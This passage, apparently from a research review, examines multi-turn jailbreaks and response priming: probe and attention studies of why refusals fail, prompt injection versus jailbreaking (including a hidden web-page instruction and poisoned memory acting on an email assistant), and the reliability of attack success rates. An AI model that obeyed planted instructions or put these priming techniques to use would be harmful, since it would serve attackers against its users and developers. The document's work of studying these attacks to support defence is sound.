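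The conversation may lead the model to represent harmful content as harmless. Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They trained probes on harmful and harmless answers to single requests, which were more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then took the final harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many of the preceding turns were in the model's context. The wording of the answers stayed the same, so any change in the probes' outputs had to come from the context.

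The probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when the context included more turns. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn. Replacing the entire history with a direct request for the harmful content sharply increased the share classified as harmful.

The role of the model's own answers was less clear. Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model from reading its earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations this made the final answer look more harmful, but in others made little difference, perhaps because the user's questions alone made the answer look harmless. Putting the conversation into a single user message barely changed the readings, which fits Miao and colleagues' earlier finding that role labels contribute little.

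Five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the attack had succeeded. They also acknowledge that the probes, which were trained only on single requests, may be detecting some other difference between those requests and a long conversation.

### Evidence that the harm becomes easier to detect

A later study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined Crescendo and two other attacks on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. At the end of the user's messages, they calculated a harm direction:

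d = mean(a | harmful goal) − mean(a | harmless goal)

Here *a* stands for the activations, and *d* points from the average activations for conversations with a harmless goal to the average for those with a harmful one. A new conversation whose activations lie further along *d* looks more like the harmful examples. This measure separated the two kinds of conversation better in later turns than in early ones, and it generally worked best when the model had the full history.

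Husieva and Alvarez also calculated a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough measure of refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the harm direction. They conclude that the harm representation becomes clearer during these attacks without a matching increase in whatever produces a refusal, so the attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

The disagreement with Bullwinkel and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because one study examined the final answer with probes trained on single requests, while the other examined the user's messages and got its best results from directions calculated from whole conversations. The activations could contain clear evidence of harm in a form that those probes can't detect. If safety training on single requests has the same limitation, the model would fail to refuse even though a specially trained detector could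 identify the attack.

That possibility depends on what the detector has learned. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, so we would expect them to be easier to classify, as they are. The harmful conversations also came from attack programs, so the detector may have learned to recognize those programs' style of questioning. The researchers measured the activations but didn't change them, so the study doesn't show that the information the detector uses affects the model's replies.

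### Attention to the final request

Another proposal is that the final request receives too little attention in a long conversation. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* (AAAI 2025), Du, Mo and colleagues tested 100 conversations on Llama-2-7B. Each moved from a harmless question to a harmful one over five turns, and 22 of the attacks succeeded. They then averaged the attention that each reply's tokens gave to every earlier message, across all layers and attention heads.

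The model attended less to the final request in the successful attacks than in the failed ones, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. It also attended more to its earlier answers than to the questions in the middle of the conversation, which received almost no attention. Du and colleagues suggest that the long history dilutes attention to harmful words until the model no longer treats the request as harmful.

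The model's decision to refuse or comply could easily cause the difference in attention, rather than result from it. Du and colleagues measured attention from the second token of the reply onwards, when the model may already have started to refuse or comply. A refusal mostly comments on the request, while a helpful answer draws on earlier material, so attention would probably differ between them even if it had no influence on the decision. They also give an example in which one word's share of attention fell from 11% to 2% when a conversation preceded the request. Some fall is inevitable, because attention is shared across all the input and the conversation makes the input longer.

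### Measurements during a one-word attack

*One Word at a Time* (Arif, Deng et al., 2026) studies an attack that collects several one-word answers about a harmful subject before asking for a full explanation. In some versions the model writes these words, and in others the attacker forges them. The researchers calculated a refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far the model's activations lay along it. The value was high for a direct harmful request, but it fell as the one-word answers accumulated and eventually became negative.

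This seems to show that refusal weakens over the conversation, which would be closer to the findings of Bullwinkel and colleagues than to those of Husieva and Alvarez. But Arif and colleagues reported the layer where the attack and the direct request differed most, and choosing a layer this way tends to exaggerate the effect. The final message is also much less explicit than the direct request, so a lower value might be due to its wording rather than a lasting change caused by the earlier answers.

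Their second measure, a "safety direction", is harder to interpret. They calculated it by comparing safe and harmful answers to direct requests, prefills and their own attacks. Since the model refused nearly all the direct requests, most of the harmful answers must have come from attacked conversations. The measure may therefore partly reflect whether the model is under attack, in which case it would naturally change when the attack begins. Arif and colleagues caution that neither direction fully predicts what the model will do.

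### Gaps in the training examples

The training data could explain all these findings more simply. If nearly all the refusals in training follow a single, openly harmful request, training does little to teach a model to refuse when the harm emerges gradually. This would fit Lu and colleagues' account, since a vague request at the end of a long conversation resembles few of the training examples.

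The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B with a version that other researchers had trained to disrupt its own harmful answers, a method called circuit breakers. In the original tests of that method, new single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the retrained version, not much less than the 64.2% against the original. A defence trained on single requests evidently gave much less protection in conversations. Comparing 3.8% with 54.2% exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the figures come from different tests and each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and withdraw up to ten questions.

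Lyu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful text at the start of a reply, and another to recover from harmful text inserted in the middle of a refusal. They trained a third copy only on ordinary refusals. Each attack then supplied 25 tokens of harmful text.

| What the training covered | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text in the middle |
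|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from the middle | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Each copy best resisted the attack it had trained against. Lyu and colleagues write that training on the start "transfers poorly" to insertions, but it still cut the insertions' success rate from about 77% to 18%. Models seem to learn something general from such examples as well as something specific to their position, so developers may not need to cover every case.

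That matters because they couldn't cover every conversation anyway. If an attacker could choose from only ten kinds of message at each turn, five turns would allow 100,000 possible sequences.

None of these studies directly tested whether gaps in the training data are the main cause. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful subjects and the same number of refusals. One copy would see only single requests, while the other would also see requests that become harmful during a conversation. If the second copy resisted new kinds of multi-turn attack much better without refusing more harmless requests, this would be good evidence that the gaps are the main cause.

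The training-data explanation and shallow refusal are also more compatible than they first appear. Qi and colleagues blame missing examples, while Lyu and colleagues blame a weak training signal at later tokens. Recovery examples, in which a refusal follows harmful text, address both problems. They supply the missing examples, and they produce a strong training signal because such a refusal is initially very unlikely.

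### Why prefill results may not apply to conversations

It would be convenient if the detailed findings about prefills also explained attacks over many turns. The two situations differ in several ways that matter to the explanations:

| | Prefill after a direct request | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Openly harmful | Often harmless when read alone |
| Start of the reply | The attacker writes it | The model writes it |
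| Harm reading of the request | Cannot change | May change with the history |
| Text that the model continues | The current reply | Earlier questions and answers |

The swearing experiment by Russinovich and colleagues suggests that earlier turns and a strong prefill affect refusal differently, although it covered only one conversation. LLaMA-2 still refused at the end of that conversation if the last message named the forbidden word, so the earlier turns had not removed its ability to refuse. Kwon thinks a strong prefill overpowers that ability.

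The two kinds of priming can also add to each other. Arif and colleagues compared an ordinary prefill alone with one that followed several forged one-word answers. The combination succeeded more often on 16 of 21 open models, and on Qwen-2.5-72B the success rate rose from 44% to 76%. If both worked in exactly the same way, a strong prefill might leave little for the forged answers to add. But the combined attack also worded its final request differently and asked for a particular style, so the forged answers may not account for the whole increase.

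The difference also affects where to look for signs of harm. In a prefill attack, the model processes an openly harmful request before the prefill begins, so the prefill doesn't affect a probe applied to that request. In the film club, the final message only asks the assistant to complete its summary, so a probe applied to that message alone has no spoiler to detect. If the history is included, the probe's result depends on how a conversation changes the model's activations, which is the same unsettled question.

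## How does response priming differ from single-shot prompt injection?

Prompt injection is the best-known attack on software built around language models. In its simplest, single-shot form, an attacker uses one piece of text to instruct the model, in a single exchange, to do something that the developer or user never asked for. The film club attack differs from most prompt injection because none of its messages contains an instruction to ignore the developer. But response priming and prompt injection overlap, and security organisations disagree about what counts as prompt injection.

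### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A badly written program joins its own database command to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types another command, the database may carry it out.

Applications built on language models also combine the developer's instructions with other people's text. Willison's blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) describes a translation app whose developer tells the model to translate the user's text into French. One user instead asks for the text in the voice of an eighteenth-century pirate, and the app responds in that voice.

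The analogy fails when it comes to the remedy, as David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A database can keep commands and data apart, so a well-written program can rule out SQL injection. A language model has no such separation. If s is the developer's instructions, d is text from elsewhere, and ∥ means "joined end to end", the model's answer is:

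r = M(s ∥ d)

Nothing in this calculation forces the model to treat d as mere data, even if role markers show where d begins.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere distinguish direct from indirect injection. A direct injection comes from the system's main user, as in the pirate example. In an indirect injection, a third party plants text in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

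### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

By the definition in Willison's March 2024 post, response priming counts as prompt injection only when it attacks an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. He distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which targets the safety restrictions built into the model itself.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, has taken the opposite view, calling jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025). MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies it the same way. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* says this grouping has some logic, since both attacks use crafted input to change a model's behaviour, but warns that it can hide practical differences.

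OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks in August 2026. It now defines prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by Respan, which sells security tests for AI agents. Nearly every jailbreak fits that definition, including response priming.

In a note on NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison criticised an earlier edition for treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition moves towards a compromise with a broader category, "direct prompting attack", which covers anything the main user does to attack the system through its input. Jailbreaks, direct prompt injections and Crescendo all belong to it.

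The new scheme is not entirely consistent. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the main user, but they also list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, where the attacker is someone other than that user. They still index the whole category of direct prompting attacks under "Prompt Injection".

Other definitions of prompt injection vary just as much. David C's resembles Willison's, but NCSC's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* also counts cases where a user gets a model to produce offensive content. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, used the term more narrowly in October 2025, for malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails and other sources. Even the pirate example would not qualify under that definition. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes treating jailbreaking as a subset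 of prompt injection until an online conversation changed that view.

The choice of words has practical consequences. Willison warns that a company might buy a "prompt injection" detector that the vendor trained on jailbreaks. The detector could block a sentimental story that asks for forbidden information, yet allow an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email's request is harmful only because of who is asking and what the assistant can access.

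Willison also argued in 2024 that prompt injection is the more serious threat, because it can expose private data or trigger real actions, while a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. But the possible harm from a jailbreak grows as models become more capable.

OWASP's ranking can't settle the matter because its definition of injection is so broad. Prompt injection still ranks first, although Respan reports that it would fall outside the top ten if OWASP ranked risks only by the number of recorded incidents. The project's leaders think companies' defences keep that number down, but it could also be low because there are few attempts.

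Willison's narrower definition of prompt injection is more useful than OWASP's for understanding response priming, because it identifies a specific weakness in which the application gives one party's text the authority of another's. A definition that covers all unwanted behaviour doesn't separate that weakness from a model's tendency to continue the conversation it is given.

### A web page and a film club

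Suppose someone asks an email assistant to read a web page about garden furniture and then answer their messages. The page's author has hidden a sentence on the page telling AI assistants to add a line praising tomatoes to every email. The assistant reads the page and then ends every reply with a line praising tomatoes.

The attack depends on that one sentence, so if somebody deletes it before the assistant reads the page, the emails are normal. The sentence also looks out of place to anyone who finds it, because a page about garden furniture wouldn't normally contain instructions for an email assistant. The user did nothing wrong and may not notice the line until a colleague asks about it.

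In the film club example, the attacker is the user, who openly asks for each answer and gets it. No single message contains the attack, and the assistant writes most of the revealing text.

David C compares a model under injection to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that has been tricked into acting for someone without them. This describes the email assistant well, since it uses the owner's mailbox to carry out a stranger's wishes. It fits the film club assistant less well, because that assistant answers the person talking to it and fails by giving them an answer it should have withheld.

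The table compares typical cases:

| | Single-shot prompt injection | Response priming over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user, or a third party whose text the model reads | Usually the user |
| Rules that the attack breaks | The developer's or user's instructions | Usually the limits set by safety training |
| Text that carries the attack | An instruction in one message, page or file | Earlier answers and a request that builds on them |
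| Suspicious when read alone? | Often, unless the attacker disguises it | Often not |
| Exchanges needed | One | Several |
| Likely victims | The user or the application's owner | Anyone the forbidden content could harm |
| Where a defender must look | Text from outside and the actions that follow | The whole conversation and the new answer |

### When the rule belongs to the developer

The film club example doesn't fit the table perfectly. Its rule comes from the developer's system instructions, which the software joins to the members' messages. By Willison's definition, a member who gets around the rule has therefore carried out a prompt injection, even though no message tells the assistant to disregard the rule.

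If safety training had taught the model never to reveal endings and there were no system instructions, the same four messages would be a jailbreak rather than an injection. The attack would work in much the same way, so sorting attacks by whose rule they break can separate attacks that use the same mechanism.

Willison acknowledges this kind of overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system instructions, where an injection can override them. ChatGPT's image-generation instructions, for example, included many such restrictions in 2023.

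The two attacks also differ in what the attacker's text is meant to do. Schneier (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes researchers who group injection and jailbreaking together as "prompt hacking", in which attackers get models to ignore their original instructions and follow malicious ones. That description fits the pirate example but fits the film club example poorly, because the member never gives the assistant competing instructions.

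### Forged turns in a single request

An attacker can carry out response priming in a single request, either by sending a whole forged history or by pasting a forged dialogue into one user message, as Miao and colleagues did. In both cases, the model reads several turns even though it has not yet answered anything.

Forged turns are untrusted text presented as the model's own, but whether they breach anyone's trust depends on who sends them. When a provider lets developers write assistant messages, a developer who forges a harmful answer is misusing a permitted feature to attack the model's safety training, rather than subverting someone else's application.

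Now suppose the film club's website stores each conversation in the member's browser and sends it back to the server with every new message. A member could add the invented answer to the stored copy, and the server would pass it to the model as the assistant's. The developer meant members to write only their own messages, so this is prompt injection as well as response priming. But the text that reaches the model could be identical in both cases, so inspecting it would not reveal which kind of attack had taken place.

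A dialogue pasted into an ordinary message is harder to classify. The user is allowed to write anything there, and the software correctly labels all of it as the user's, but the model may still process part of it as if it came from another role. Willison quotes research on this kind of role confusion in which rewriting attack text to look less like the expected format cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, even though both versions meant the same thing to a human reader.

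### Requests for an opening or style

The NIST taxonomy uses the word "injection" for some attacks in which the user makes an open request in their own message. "Prefix injection" means asking a model to begin its response with an agreeing phrase, and "style injection" means asking for or ruling out certain writing styles. These attacks can work without any system instructions to override, so they would be jailbreaks under Willison's definition.

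A prefill is a less clear case, because the caller writes words that appear as the model's. If the provider offers prefilling as a feature, the caller is allowed to write them, just as a developer may be allowed to write earlier assistant messages. It would be different if a member of the film club found a way to write the start of the assistant's reply through the website.

### The chatbot that answered as a gerbil

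Retrieved text can change a model's answers even when there is no attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for one of his software tools. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil.

The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The documentation did not cover the meaning of life, but this kind of search always returns the closest matches, however poor. It returned release notes containing a sample conversation in which a user asked a model to pretend to be a gerbil, and the model gave two answers in character, one about snacks.

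Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection and points to the instruction to play a gerbil. But the passage also included the gerbil's replies, which are earlier answers in a distinctive voice. The chatbot may have followed the instruction, continued the pattern of the replies, or both. Testing the passage with only the replies, and then with only the instruction, would help separate the two explanations. If the replies alone had the same effect, this would be response priming by text that nobody wrote for that purpose.

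### Agents that read their own work

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps. As Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the software sends the model a prompt, acts on the output, for example by calling another program, and puts the result into the next prompt. The conversation history then grows as follows:

H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(a_t, o_t)}

Here a_t is the action that the model writes at step t, and o_t is the result that comes back. If o_t contains a web page or an email, a stranger may have written part of it. The action a_t is always the model's own text, but it may reflect what a stranger wrote in an earlier result.

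An attack on an agent can therefore start as injection and continue as response priming. After the email assistant has sent ten emails with a line about tomatoes, its history contains the web page's instruction and ten examples of the assistant following it. If the software then removes the page from the history to save space, the assistant might keep adding the line because all its earlier emails have one. Wan and colleagues found that agents tend to copy their earlier replies, which makes this plausible, though they didn't study injected text.

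A simple experiment could measure how much the page and the assistant's earlier emails each contribute. Researchers would let the assistant write several emails, then remove either the page or those emails before asking for another. If the line usually still appeared without the page, the assistant's own answers would be enough to sustain the attack. If it disappeared, the attack would still depend mostly on the page's instruction.

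Injection can itself take several steps. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which the first planted text only sends the model to another page that contains more instructions. They also describe an email that gets an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, so the model's output becomes the injection that other assistants read.

### Memory that lasts beyond the conversation

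Some assistants save notes for use in later conversations. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 edition lists this memory as a route for prompt injection, because an attacker who gets text into it can affect every later session that reads it.

The email assistant might save a note that its user likes to end messages with a line about tomatoes. When the user starts a new conversation a week later, the assistant reads the note and adds the line again. The web page is gone and nobody in the conversation is hostile. Someone who checked only the new conversation would find a harmless-looking preference in the assistant's own words.

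If an assistant saves a stranger's instruction as one of the user's preferences, that is still an injection, because the instruction now carries the user's authority. It is also close to response priming, because text the model wrote earlier shapes its later answers. The same thing could happen by accident if the assistant took a joke seriously and saved it as a preference.

### Turns and trust are separate dimensions

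These cases differ in how many exchanges or steps the attack needs and, independently, in whether it breaches trust. Breaching trust here means giving one party's text authority that the system reserves for another party.

| Attack | Exchanges or steps | Breach of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot prompt injection | One | Yes |
| Priming with the model's real answers | Several | No, if users write only their own messages |
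| Forged turns from a developer with permission to write them | One is enough | No, although the label is false |
| Forged turns from a user without that permission | One is enough | Yes |
| Dialogue pasted into a user's message | One is enough | Unclear, since the label is correct but the text may pass as another role's |
| Prefill through a feature the provider offers | One | No |
| Requested framing | One or several | No |
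| Planted tool result or memory that primes later steps | Several | Yes |
| Accidental priming by retrieved text or memory | One or several | There may be a breach, but there is no attacker |

Crescendo and single-shot injection are easy to tell apart because they differ both in how they reach the model and in how they shape the answer. Most of the difficult cases differ from one of these attacks in only one of those ways. For example, a forged history from an unauthorised user reaches the model as a single-shot injection does, but shapes the answer as Crescendo does.

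Perfectly separating trusted from untrusted text would not stop a Crescendo attack, because every message in that conversation is already labeled correctly. A detector that looks only for gradual escalation would miss the sentence about tomatoes, because the full request appears at once.

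## How often does it succeed, and how reliable are the figures?

Success rates for response priming range from almost zero to nearly 100%. In MT-JailBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the rate for GPT-5 alone varies between 7.6% and 81.1% on the same 159 harmful requests. Part of that gap comes from differences between the attacks, and much of the rest comes from how many attempts the attacker could make and how strictly the researchers judged the answers.

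### What goes into a success rate

A success rate depends on the harmful requests in the test, the model or service that receives them, the attempt budget and the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual calculation in roughly this form:

ASR = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K ]

Here n is the number of requests, q_i is the i-th request, and y_{i,t} is the target's answer to it on attempt t. K is the largest number of attempts allowed. The judge J returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The bracket is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded.

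The success rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once. Suppose a member of the film club tries to get the endings of 50 films and makes ten attempts at each. If the assistant gives away 20 endings, once each, the success rate is 40%, although only 20 of its 500 answers (4%) contain a spoiler.

The number of requests limits how precise the success rate can be. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 requests, and about 8 points with 159. A set with many mild requests gives a higher rate. For a commercial service, the rate also reflects any filters the company runs around the model.

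### What retries do to the rate

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. The chance rises only because the attacker tries more times. Even a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

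Repeated attempts can be independent only if their results can differ. Chat services usually pick each token partly at random, but researchers often turn the randomness off to make their results repeatable, and the same message then gets the same answer every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, had to turn the randomness up and rerun all its experiments. It recommends reporting how many of the answers to each request are distinct. In its main results after the change, typically 97% to 100% of the answers to a request were distinct.

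The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do. The average chance per attempt is still 20%, but after ten attempts the success rate is about 50%, not the 89% the formula gives, and more attempts will barely raise it.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately:

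ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C N^(−α)

The constants C and α depend on how the chances are spread across the requests. If many requests have a chance close to zero, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper states this the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

They tested the formula with three single-message attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple retry formula to each request's observed rate gave an average error of 12 points. That method gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of succeeding later, although it might succeed on the 300th attempt.

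The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which made around 10,000 attempts per request on mid-sized open models, casts doubt on using any single formula to forecast success from the number of attempts. It found that the shape of the success curve depended on the hardest of its 400 requests, so a forecast based on one test set may fail on another.

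### What counts as a success

The simplest judge is a program that looks for common refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared this keyword check with two other judges, using eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was the highest of the eight under the keyword check, at 96.0%, but the lowest, at 2.7%, when a language model assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 selected answers were just the request translated back into English.

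A judge's mistakes also add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 attempts is 63%.

The same researchers sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, 100 times each. The keyword check had counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers it counted a success for all 50 requests. The stricter judge counted 25, and an informal reading of the answers suggested about 21. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase.

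Even the lowest of these figures is high for a test with no jailbreak. The model sometimes complied just because someone asked often enough. An attack that gets 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 attempts at the plain request, rather than with one.

### Five attacks under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues removed some of these differences by running five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door attack, in one framework. The other three are Chain of Attack, which uses a planned series of messages that come steadily closer to the goal; ActorBreaker, which approaches the goal through related people or things; and X-Teaming, which uses several language models to plan conversations and revise failed messages.

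The requests came from HarmBench, and the targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. The same model wrote the messages for all five attacks. Each attack ran with two budgets, and both limited a conversation to five turns. The larger budget stayed close to the attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, including retries and restarts. The smaller budget allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

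The smaller budget lowered some attacks' success rates much more than others'. On GPT-5, with each attack using its own judge, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%. Both rely heavily on going back or starting again. Crescendo stayed between 24% and 25%.

The researchers then applied three judges to the same answers. One was a yes-or-no judge adapted from Chain of Attack, another was a yes-or-no judge adapted from the foot-in-the-door attack, and the third was a five-point scale that the remaining attacks used. The results for GPT-4o show how much depends on the judge:

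| Attack | Own judge, 50 exchanges | All three judges agree, 50 exchanges | All three judges agree, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

The foot-in-the-door attack's success rate fell by 69 percentage points when all three judges had to agree, while Crescendo's fell by only nine. Crescendo moves from fourth in the first column to first in the last. Its small rise with the smaller budget is probably due to chance, which gives some idea of how much these figures vary between runs.

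On GPT-5, with ten exchanges and success counted only when all judges agreed, the five attacks succeeded on 7.6% to 25.2% of requests. The two most successful attacks differed by 11 requests out of 159, which could be due to chance.

The strict figures may be too low, because a single overcautious judge can veto a real success. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share the same blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models or people would be. GPT-4o was also one of the targets.

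The 17.6% figure for the foot-in-the-door attack may also be too low because some conversations may have ended too early. In this framework, an attack normally stops once its own judge marks an answer as successful. A lenient judge can therefore end a conversation at a weak answer, when a few more turns might have produced a more harmful one.

Even so, the 86.8% success rate originally reported for the foot-in-the-door attack looks inflated. The two yes-or-no judges were about equally lenient on most attacks, but the Chain of Attack judge rated less than half as many of the foot-in-the-door answers successful as that attack's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges may be fitted too closely to the attacks they come with.

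### Are multi-turn attacks just repeated attempts?

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five answers from the model, and an attack that restarts gets many more. These extra answers could be the main reason multi-turn attacks do well. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang and others, 2025) raised this objection, and several later results support it.

*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack, succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the difference to adapting to the model's replies and wearing down its defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real repetition would probably achieve less, since some requests are harder than others. Even so, comparing five turns with one can't show how much the conversation added beyond the extra attempts.

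Some multi-turn attacks hardly use their later turns. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a model to persuade other models over up to five turns and tested it with 543 requests on each of four targets. The median successful attack worked at the first turn, when there was no earlier answer to prime the target. This may not be typical, because the training rewarded early success. Still, the reported success rate for a multi-turn attack can consist mostly of single-turn successes.

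The most direct test is in an appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper about detecting misuse. An attacking model had ten turns to jailbreak its target and learned after each one whether it had succeeded and whether a monitor had caught it. The researchers used 100 requests and ran the attack 20 times on each. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, they estimated the result of repeating the first turn T times as:

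P(repetition) = 1 − (1 − M/20)^T

Summed over all requests, this was higher than the adaptive attack's actual success for every T above 1. It remained higher with improved attacker instructions, which raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%. When the attacker could also see examples from other runs, the adaptive attack did better, but by a negligible margin.

The estimate probably understates the effect of repetition, because a request with no successes in 20 runs is counted as impossible, the error that Feng and colleagues corrected. However, the "turns" were successive attempts by the attacking model, and it isn't clear that the target saw them as one conversation. The experiment shows that learning from failure added little, but it may not have tested priming with the target's own answers.

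Zhang and colleagues found something similar for whole conversations. They ran one attack up to 15 times with the same general plan, with only chance making the conversations differ, and another with a new plan for each run. The two attacks eventually reached similar success rates, so much of the apparent benefit of elaborate planning seems to come from repeated attempts.

Other results are hard to explain by repetition alone. In the experiments by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, repeating a request within a conversation helped little, but changing only the order of the preliminary questions made a large difference on some models. They also separately tested the parts of an attack that combines several parallel routes to the goal with a chain of reasoning along each route. Adding routes helped less and less, as we would expect from extra attempts, but removing the reasoning chains reduced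 success substantially on all three target models.

*MultiBreak* allowed only one attempt per conversation and still found higher success rates for longer conversations. For the kinds of request that succeeded least often as single messages, extending them to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. This comparison may favour conversations, because the benchmark sorts its dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which suggests that the dialogues had already worked on some model.

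Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only its arrangement. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could succeed or fail depending on whether it arrived in one turn or several, and that resistance to one form didn't guarantee resistance to the other. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested forged dialogues on four open models. The full dialogue succeeded on 97.5% of requests on average, the same text in a single user message on 73.5%, and the final request alone on 37.5%.

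A program found those dialogues by searching for ones that worked in dialogue form, which puts the single-message version at a disadvantage. Miao and colleagues built their forged dialogues from fixed patterns instead, and lost only about four points when they put everything into one message.

The objection therefore seems right about many published comparisons, in which the multi-turn attack gets several chances and the single-turn attack gets one. But it doesn't explain why order matters when the number of turns stays the same. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of answers from the target, for example ten conversations of five turns against 50 fresh attempts with the best single message. The multi-turn attack would also need to build on the target's own answers.

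### How much models differ

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons between companies' models. Their program generates forged dialogues, scores the target's answer to each one, and uses the best dialogues as examples for the next attempts. It sends each dialogue to the target in a single request.

Researchers tried up to 100 dialogues for each of 50 HarmBench requests. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate was 40% after ten attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. If all requests had been equally hard and each attempt independent, a 40% success rate after ten attempts would have risen to 99% after 100. The actual rate was lower, even though later attempts were adjusted based on earlier failures, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

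They then sent 40 dialogues that had earned the highest score on gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five commercial models. Scores ran from 0 for a full refusal to 5 for detailed instructions that a novice could follow. A 4 meant nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use after a little more research.

| Model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Full refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
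| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its scores for GPT-5 cover only 39 dialogues. It also reports 40 dialogues with the top score on gpt-oss-120b, although its main results imply that only 36 of the 50 requests reached that score. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the overall findings.

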